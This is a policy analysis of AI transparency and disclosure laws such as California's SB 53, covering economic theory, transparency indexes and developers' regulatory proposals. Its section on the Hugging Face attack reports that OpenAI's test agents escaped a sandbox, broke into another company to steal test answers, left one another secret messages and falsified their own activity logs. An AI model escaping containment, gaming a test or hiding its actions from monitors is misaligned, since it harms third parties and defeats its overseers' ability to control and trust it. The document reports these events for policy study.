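1. At first nobody publishes a score, so customers treat every model as a 50. Developers above 50 are losing money from this, and they publish.
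2. The silent developers now have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Those above 25 publish.
3. The silent average falls to 12.5, and those above 12.5 publish.
4. The average falls to 6.25, and the process repeats.

After seven rounds, only developers with scores below 0.8 are still silent, and in the end only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Customers who foresee this will assume from the start that a silent developer scored zero, so the whole process can happen immediately.

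In such a market, developers would also have little reason to fight a disclosure law, since it would require only what they already do. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a research review focused on healthcare, education and finance, reports that unraveling often does not occur in practice.

### Why the argument breaks down for frontier models

**Disclosure costs something.** A developer that publishes a test result spends staff time, may expose trade secrets, and gives plaintiffs a document to use in court. Suppose these costs equal what the developer would earn from seeming 10 points safer. A developer with score *t* is then indifferent between publishing and silence when

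*t* − 10 = *t* / 2

The left side is what it gets by publishing, and the right side is the average score of the developers that don't publish. The solution is *t* = 20, so every developer scoring below 20 doesn't publish. Doubling the cost of publishing doubles this cutoff.

**Customers bear only part of the harm.** Since a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people, suppose that customers pay only a quarter as much for each point of safety. Publishing costs the same in dollars, but that cost now equals the value of 40 points. The cutoff rises to 80, and four-fifths of developers stay silent. Better-informed customers would not solve this, because they would still pay only for their own safety.

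Customers may not know whether a developer has run a test, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent and pass as one that never ran it. Suppose again that disclosure is free, and that 25 of 100 developers never ran the test. Their models average 50. Of the other 75, the 25 with scores below about 33 average about 17. If those 25 stay silent, customers see 50 silent developers whose models average about 33, and none of the 25 can do better by publishing.

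Developers' claims are hard to check. Milgrom's theory of voluntary disclosure assumes that a salesman cannot lie, and he suggests two reasons this might be true: a product demonstration could expose a lie, or truth-in-advertising laws could forbid it. A customer cannot ask for a demonstration that a model refuses to help a skilled attacker build a weapon, so the theory partly depends on regulation. SB 53 provides some of that regulation by banning false statements about catastrophic risk.

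When unraveling fails, a disclosure law changes what companies disclose, and those that were silent stand to lose from it. Dranove and Jin cite an argument that such laws are hard to pass because the benefits are spread over millions of consumers, while the costs fall on a few highly motivated sellers.

### Three attempts to measure disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about one flagship model from each. The questions cover the data, computing power and labor behind the model (34), the model and its release (30), and its use afterward (36). Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89 percent of the time, and companies could contest the results.

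The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts then assigned the grades.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight promises that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024 on topics such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked only for evidence the companies had made public through December 2024.

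The table gives the results for eight companies. A dash means that the researchers did not score the company.

| Company | Transparency score, 2023 | Transparency score, 2024 | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety grade, 2026 | White House indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | C | 83% |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | C | 77% |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | – | 67% |
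| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | D+ | 67% |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | – | 53% |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | F | – |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | F | – |

The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The remaining companies in the 2025 edition were Writer (72), AI21 Labs (66), DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26) and Midjourney (14).

The fall in scores looks worse than it was because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. Scores also depend on how much work a company puts into answering. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those, including Anthropic and xAI, for which the researchers had to gather the information.

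But some companies also became less open. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it declined to name a provider. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy.

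The total score is a poor guide to disclosure about catastrophic risk, because many of the questions concern other things. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* highlights ten companies that disclosed nothing about their energy use, carbon emissions or water use, which matter for other reasons. IBM's score of 95 was for a model in its Granite family, and the company put the total cost of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million. A company with a small model and business customers gives up less by being open than one racing to build the most capable model.

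Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. The theory predicts roughly this gap when customers pay for capability and other people bear much of the harm. Wan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that capability results help sell a model while risk results could invite lawsuits.

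The index also gives the unraveling theory some support. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products and so have reason to ask questions. But Amazon, which the researchers also class as business-focused, scored only 39. The five large companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored in the middle. The researchers guess that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

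In the safety index, the leading companies did better on information sharing than on most other subjects. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-. All three received a C+ for risk assessment. Meta received a D+ for both. Of the companies not in the table, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- overall, and DeepSeek received an F.

Besides openness, the information-sharing grade reflects a company's stance on safety regulation and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. The graders also chose their own weights within each subject. California's law had applied for five months by the evidence cutoff, so some of the disclosures they credited were no longer voluntary.

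The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that does little from one that does a lot but says little about it.

The average company met about 53 percent of the indicators for its White House promises. Microsoft, which is not in the table, met 73 percent. Nvidia and Salesforce met 50 percent, and Cohere met 43 percent. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each met 37 percent. Apple, which signed a year later than most, was last at 13 percent.

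The weakest areas included the protection of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

A zero in this study does not prove that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight promises was to report publicly and a company could have kept the others in private. Some high marks are also weak evidence that a company kept its promises. Several companies got full credit for watermarking images and audio because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also found many of the promises too vague to judge with confidence, and their two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the ratings.

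All three projects measure what companies say. A developer could earn full marks on the risk questions by publishing alarming results for a dangerous model, while a developer with excellent safeguards could score zero by not describing them. Rankings also depend heavily on the questions. OpenAI came first in the White House study but seventh of 13 in the 2025 transparency index.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned, concluded that the industry "has not yet coalesced around norms for transparency." This is consistent with the two scoring projects but does not independently confirm them, because Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead writer of the report, also worked on both the transparency index and the White House study.

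### Major models released with thin reports

The 2025 index covers models released before any of the American laws applied, and it documents several large gaps.

Meta released Llama 4 with a model card but no technical report. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta had published a paper that listed categories of behavior the model should avoid, such as help with terrorism or human trafficking. Wan and colleagues found nothing similar for Llama 4. Meta earned one of the five points on risks, for listing the risks it had considered, and none of the five for describing and testing the model's safeguards. Information about those safeguards is more valuable because Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it can run it outside Meta's control.

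xAI did worse with Grok 3. It earned none of the ten points on risks and safeguards, so it had not adequately disclosed even which risks it considered.

Google's Gemini 2.5 is a less extreme case. Google described some of its safeguards, but its only point on risks was also for listing them. It got no credit for publishing risk results at release or for naming outside testers.

Google and Meta, but not xAI, had promised the White House in 2023 that they would report publicly on the capabilities and safety of their most powerful new models. The promise did not specify how detailed a report had to be or when it was due, so it is hard to say whether the two companies broke it with these releases.

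OpenAI's report on o3 was strong on risks and safeguards but weak on how the company deals with people who misuse the model. OpenAI earned three of the five points on risks and four of the five on safeguards. On misuse, the report said little more than that the model can refuse to generate certain images. OpenAI's report on the earlier GPT-4 had explained how human reviewers and automated systems catch people who misuse the model, and how the company warns, suspends or bans them.

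The companies' explanations were often generic. Anthropic repeated for 27 of the 100 questions that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected competitive advantages. Google was more specific, saying that details about training data could help people poison the data, that figures on computing power could help rivals and attackers reverse-engineer its models, and that the industry had no standard way to report environmental effects. These reasons, which the section on secrecy takes up, may be good ones for withholding those facts, but they don't explain why a company would release a major model without publishing the results of its risk tests.

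### Disclosure beyond any duty

Developers also publish a good deal that no transparency rule, including SB 53, requires. Anthropic releases its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a model responds to users, and a detailed account of how it wants its models to behave. It has also published an analysis of a million conversations with its Claude models. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has detected and disrupted, and it has disclosed considerably more than Anthropic about how its products affect users' mental health.

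Some of these disclosures are unflattering, so they are not just advertising. Companies also respond when asked precise questions. For the 2024 transparency index, they revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies had described how they protect model weights from theft, partly because they had been asked to for the index.

Developers disclose some information voluntarily, but the evidence suggests that they do not do so reliably. Each company chooses which subjects to be open about, and it can change that choice with its next model.

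### Does voluntary practice adapt faster than law?

A common defense of leaving disclosure to companies is that AI changes too quickly for legislation. Wang and colleagues are critical of voluntary commitments overall, but they acknowledge that such commitments let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. Amodei was initially cautious about detailed legislation for similar reasons.

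Several companies had safety frameworks before any American state required one, and have revised them as the risks became clearer. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation by AI, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company.

However, the law may have prompted part of that revision. Harmful manipulation is also on the European list of systemic risks, and Wan and colleagues take Google's addition of it as evidence that the Code of Practice influenced the company. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Because companies were preparing to comply with the law, it is hard to conclude that their voluntary practice was ahead of it.

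The same freedom lets companies weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. These pledges concerned conduct, not disclosure, but they show how easily a company can withdraw a commitment that only it enforces. xAI had answered the institute's survey in the past but did not respond in 2026.

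Voluntary practice has not changed especially fast, either. Training data was among the most opaque subjects in all three editions of the transparency index, despite three years of public criticism. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies and governments were adding safety benchmarks, policies and institutes, but not fast enough to keep pace with AI deployment.

The argument from speed is strongest against a law that prescribes particular tests, since a test written into a statute in 2024 could easily be obsolete by 2026. It is much weaker against a law like SB 53, which lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds and change their methods as often as they like, provided they publish and explain material changes.

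## What the disclosure laws have produced so far

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, so there is now some early evidence on whether a transparency rule brings out information developers would otherwise withhold. Companies have published fuller safety frameworks, and a watchdog group used one of them to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules. But the public learned of the year's best-known safety failure, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, from Hugging Face and from OpenAI's voluntary statements. The state then obtained more information through a subpoena.

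### From a legal duty to a safer model

A disclosure law reduces risk when it makes a company produce a document, someone with the right knowledge reads it, and that reader gets the company to change what it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law gets 80 percent of a company's dangerous findings into a document, competent outsiders study half of those, and they can act on half of what they study. The law then makes a difference for 20 percent of the dangerous findings (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). Documenting every finding would raise this to only 25 percent, while enabling readers to act on everything they study would raise it to 40 percent.

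Disclosure under SB 53 can fail at any stage. A company sets its own danger thresholds, so its framework may commit it to very little. It must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a duty can reward a company for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously.

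Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so the people best able to judge them never see them. The researchers, journalists and campaigners who read the public documents can embarrass a company but cannot force it to do anything, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

SB 53 may also lead companies to fix problems before they publish, because they expect hostile readers. Those fixes would not appear in the public record, so the record probably understates what the law has achieved, though nobody can say by how much.

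### The frameworks companies published

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have "weak teeth." Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The law's wording permits these gaps. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the statute with ten principles for governing frontier AI and found only partial or vague alignment. On this analysis, companies must disclose what they intend to do but need not show that they have done it.

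Legal force may also have led Anthropic to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations. Gallagher is not a neutral reviewer, since he writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that brought the complaint against OpenAI. By this account, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 but did not put its strongest commitments under it. In Anthropic's defense, a company that could be fined for missing ambitious targets might stop setting them.

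Binding thresholds can also discourage developers from acknowledging dangerous capabilities, a problem Anthropic faced before any law applied. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, said the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced a very costly slowdown. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But a law that holds developers to thresholds they set themselves could put all of them under similar pressure.

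Google's case depends on when an update becomes a new model. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update, and later added that Google had run more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

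Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, users had access to a frontier model for seven days with only its predecessor's report, although SB 53 requires a report by the day of deployment. The inference is plausible but rests mainly on the scores and the timing.

An episode from 2025 best shows what legal force can add. That August, xAI's framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The company risked only criticism at the time, but a large developer that did the same in 2026 would risk a penalty.

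### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and similar misbehavior in such models, and the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

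Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

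This defense has weak points. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on substitute tests because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It explained its reading in the safety report released with the model instead of amending the framework first. Nathan Calvin of Encode disputed that the wording was ambiguous. A court might still accept a company's reasonable reading of its own unclear document, and no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

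Because OpenAI's framework and safety report were public, outsiders could compare them, and they found an apparent discrepancy within days. But outsiders cannot tell whether the state took up the complaint, because the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than follow a plan they choose themselves and be honest about it.

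### An attack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face attack tested the incident-reporting duty. OpenAI had switched off its models' usual cyber safeguards to measure their hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

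At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require an injury, a death or catastrophic damage. Only deception by a model remained, and Arnold and Llerena had worked through its elements in July:

| What SB 53 requires | How it applies to the attack |
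|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Possible, but OpenAI had not yet said whether the agents tried to hide their actions |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behavior | Arguably yes, because the test was meant to measure hacking in a sandbox and not to provoke an attack on another company |
| The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The hardest to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

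In late August, after Snow testified, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack. They found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. It remains doubtful that the attack met the requirement of increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI was the first to judge whether its own incident did.

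The New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident the same way. Bailey (2026) concluded in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that none of the three states' laws would have required a report.

Even a mandatory report might have contained little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the breach went unnoticed, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. METR and Redwood answered some such questions, but OpenAI set the terms. They examined only the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

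### What the state learned by other means

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on November 16. The state wants civil penalties and a court order that would force OpenAI to change its practices (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

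The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law in its caption. Both laws are much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards, and recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

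These are one side's claims in an open case. Lecher's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) quotes an August statement in which OpenAI said it was building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' written reasoning. The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of.

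If the figure of 80 is accurate, it supports both sides of the argument about disclosure laws. OpenAI's voluntary statements had not revealed how often it lost control of its agents, so compulsion was necessary. But the figure came from an investigator's subpoena, and the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported any of the 80 events to the state.

The number of incident reports under SB 53 is not public, and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also lets members of the public file reports, but an outsider would rarely know enough about a developer's internal tests to do so.

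California is still building its capacity to enforce SB 53. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up an AI accountability program while his office investigated xAI over sexualized images, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Enforcing SB 53 therefore competes for staff with cases that have identifiable victims.

The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so they have no compliance record. The European record is also limited. When the EU's Code of Practice opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI would have had to report it to the office within five days, but the public would not necessarily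 have seen the report.

### Evidence from other disclosure laws

The best-known evidence that mandatory disclosure works is weaker than it first appeared. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that inspection scores rose and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the health result in 2019 and found that better data did not support it. A record salmonella outbreak had hit the region before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterward, and it fell similarly in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading.

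The US Toxics Release Inventory is a better parallel. Congress created it in 1986, after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen showed that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

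Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1999. Other regulations and changes in how factories estimated their releases account for part of that decline.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that such successes are exceptional. They reviewed rules on loans, medical consent, consumer contracts and other subjects and concluded that mandated disclosure routinely fails to improve people's decisions. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and recipients read, understand and use it. Most people do not read the disclosures. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked shoppers on software companies' websites and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the license agreement.

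Disclosure about frontier AI is more like the toxics inventory than consumer fine print. The people at risk are mostly bystanders, as they are around a chemical plant. The documents can also work if only a few experts read them, as the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex showed, whereas fine print depends on millions of busy consumers.

Factories report their releases in pounds, so an investor or reporter can rank them and see whether they improve from year to year, but AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, which makes them much harder to rank. Factory releases also happen every year, while a safety framework concerns catastrophes that may never happen, so a poor framework can look adequate until one does. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's explanation of why legislators like disclosure also fits frontier AI well. A disclosure mandate looks like action and costs the government little, so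 it can pass without anyone deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### The criticism that disclosure is too weak

Transparency rules also have critics outside the industry. In June 2025, Brennan, Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that weak regulation is as bad as none. They were mainly concerned about a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop the states from going further. Such a law could make the industry look accountable while it carried on as before.

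The researchers cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as demands grew for bans on police use, several technology companies moved from resisting regulation to saying that they supported it. Washington State then passed a law, with Microsoft's backing, that provided for optional audits instead of a ban. The researchers call transparency requirements "necessary, and urgent," but they also want outright bans on the worst uses and testing before systems go into service.

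Their argument is much stronger against a federal ceiling than against a state law like SB 53, which leaves legislators free to add requirements. So far, SB 53 has not deterred further attempts at regulation. Within a year of its passage, Illinois enacted an audit requirement, and California's governor is now preparing mandatory standards.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step that would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. It identifies four gaps:

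- Nobody systematically verifies that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
- The commitments do not have to meet any standard. A company could publish a framework that says it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.
- No agency can update the duties as the technology changes. California's legislature can amend its own law fairly easily, but Congress can take years even when everyone agrees.
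- The government gets no emergency powers. If a company discovers that a model already in use poses a catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not itself require the company to reduce that risk.

The events of 2026 confirm the first two gaps, and the government's limited access to information about the Hugging Face attack suggests that the fourth matters too. The third gap explains why a law can be reasonable for California but a poor model for Congress. Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough."

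Audits alone would not close these gaps. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because the framework requires so little. In financial reporting, companies cannot write the standards for their own audits. An independent board writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision, and frontier AI has no such board.

Some critics of disclosure laws are asking for more disclosure. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). SB 53 requires no public report on a model kept for internal use, so a company could use a powerful model for months to build its successor, and the public might learn nothing until one of them went on sale. The proposal would give the federal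 government information about that internal use.

### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Supporters of SB 53 can accept much of this criticism and still defend the law as a way to learn what stronger rules should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 addresses this dilemma: it has companies disclose their practices and evidence so that legislators can write better rules later. The Reason Foundation, which is more skeptical of regulation, similarly argues in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that disclosure lets governments base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

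Several contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* have since moved to organizations with a stake in the subject. One now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. The report does not treat SB 53 as sufficient and calls for a stronger system of outside assessment. It also says California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

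Political experience supports the defense. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills through June 2026 and finds that the strictest won little support, while modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law. In 2025, the realistic alternative to SB 53 was probably no law.

Since then, however, most of the evidence that has influenced the debate has come from outside the law's reporting channels. The Hugging Face attack became public because its victim detected it and OpenAI chose to explain its own role. The law contributed less directly. The state testified that the law had required no report, which showed legislators where the definition of an incident was too narrow. Arnold and Llerena conclude from this that laws should require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt, and should give an agency the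 power to ask follow-up questions.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after legislators had softened it to overcome industry resistance. Developers that lobbied to narrow the bill cannot fairly cite the information missing under the weakened law as proof that disclosure does not work, though those that argued from the start for broader incident reporting can make that criticism in good faith.

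The state's first anonymized summary of incident reports may show whether the confidential channel has produced any information that was not already public. The summary will cover only critical safety incidents as SB 53 defines them, so it may not include the Hugging Face attack.

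## What each developer says it would accept

The largest developers still support regulation despite the weaknesses that appeared in SB 53's first year. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all said that frontier AI needs it, and each had proposed measures beyond disclosure. They disagree about who should check a developer's work and whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Meta rejects any review before release.

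The table shows each company's answers to the same five questions. The answers come from the companies' own policy documents, except that most of the answers for Microsoft and Meta come from a comparison in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

| | Frameworks and reports | Incident reporting | Independent audits | Government power to block a release | State or federal rules |
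|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Required, with a risk report every six months | Required within 15 days | Required, with a published review | Yes | Both, unless Congress passes a law at least as strong |
| OpenAI | Required | Required | Required | Unclear | States for now, federal later |
| Google | Published framework for every frontier developer | Yes, no deadline given | Annual and confidential | No, developers certify themselves | Federal lead |
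| Microsoft (mostly 2023) | Annual transparency report | – | Testing as part of licensing | Yes, through a license | Critical of the current patchwork |
| Meta | – | Cooperation with law enforcement | Absent from its essay, but accepted in the White House Accord | No | Stresses cooperation with the federal government |

A dash means that Pielemeier and colleagues' summary records no position, which is different from opposition.

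### Reports and incidents

Disclosure is the least disputed subject. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all want every frontier developer to publish a safety framework. All three already publish one, as SB 53 has required since January, so this part of their proposals would add little to their burden.

Anthropic asks for the most. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments, Anthropic (2026) proposes a public risk report at least every six months, in addition to a system card for each major new model. The risk report would cover substantially riskier models that a company uses only internally, which SB 53 leaves out of its public reports. It should let a reader follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who knows everything the developer knows. Each company would also certify every year that it had followed its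 own framework and would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

These duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. The spending test would cover a well-funded developer that had yet to sell much. Anthropic limits the duties to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Pielemeier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Google include additional risks.

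Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, would close one gap in SB 53's incident rules by requiring developers to report a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. But it leaves another gap open by keeping California's wording on deceptive models, including the requirement that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack a month after the framework was published, and that attack would have raised the same doubt under Anthropic's definition as it did under SB 53.

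OpenAI has since proposed a rule that closely fits the attack. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, set out its position in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing if a model under development or evaluation got past another organization's security without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, so the notice would mainly have told it sooner who was responsible. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but was still working out which ones to include.

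Google lists incident reporting as something a national framework should cover, but gives no deadline or definition. Microsoft's blueprint calls for advance notice of large training runs, which would alert a government before a model exists. Pielemeier and colleagues write that Meta is the only one of the five to call explicitly for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents, and they describe it as quiet on transparency reporting.

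### What an audit would check

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all endorse outside checks, but of different kinds. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help make a pathogen, uses a test that too easily gives a safe result, and reports a low risk. An auditor who only checks whether the company followed its framework would confirm that it ran the test as promised, while an evaluator who assesses the risk independently could say that the test was inadequate.

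Anthropic wants the second kind of check. Within six months after a law is enacted, each large developer would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, get access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's main claims. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

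Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes starting with the narrower check, in which established audit firms would examine each year whether a company followed its own framework. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could correct problems before the report became final, and the report would go confidentially to an industry-funded regulator. Google's reasons are that substantive benchmarks do not exist yet and that wider access could expose intellectual property and security weaknesses. Audits could become substantive once the benchmarks exist. The public would still learn less than under the Illinois act.

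Google is also unclear about how binding it means the audits to be. Its white paper names annual audits as an element of meaningful policy, but adds that for now developers "could" contract with auditors. Google's president of global affairs called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026).

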